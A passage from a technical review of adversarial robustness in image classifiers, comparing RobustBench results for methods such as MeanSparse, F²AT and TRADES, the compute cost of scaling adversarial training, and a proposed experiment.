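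MeanSparse also produced the highest RobustBench entry on ImageNet, raising a Swin-L transformer's robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. In 2026, Bunzel still lists this result and the CIFAR-10 result of 75.28% as the best, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher ImageNet result, 71.0%, for a transformer with about a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned web images. To keep the computation manageable, they first trained on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with weak two-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as it did for the previous best model.

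| Dataset and budget | Network and method | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-34-10, F²AT | None | 85.64% | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16, TRADES | Hundreds of millions, generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | The same | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, TRADES | 50 million, generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |
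| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | None | 78.86% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | Over a billion, from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |

F²AT is almost 25 points behind the CIFAR-10 record, and BPFC, with 34.4% under PGD, is further behind. Most of that gap is due to scale, so it is weak evidence of how well the bit-plane losses work.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling up adversarial training to reach the expected ceiling of about 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their answers imply an average human accuracy of 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team members judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had hidden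 the labelled object or made it look like something else.

Because this training takes so much compute, a loss that gained even two points without further scaling would be valuable. F²AT's losses could be added to the same training setup, since they don't depend on where the images come from. A useful experiment would train a mid-sized network on generated images with a well-tuned TRADES loss, then add F²AT's losses at K = 2 and at K = 8, running each version with several seeds.
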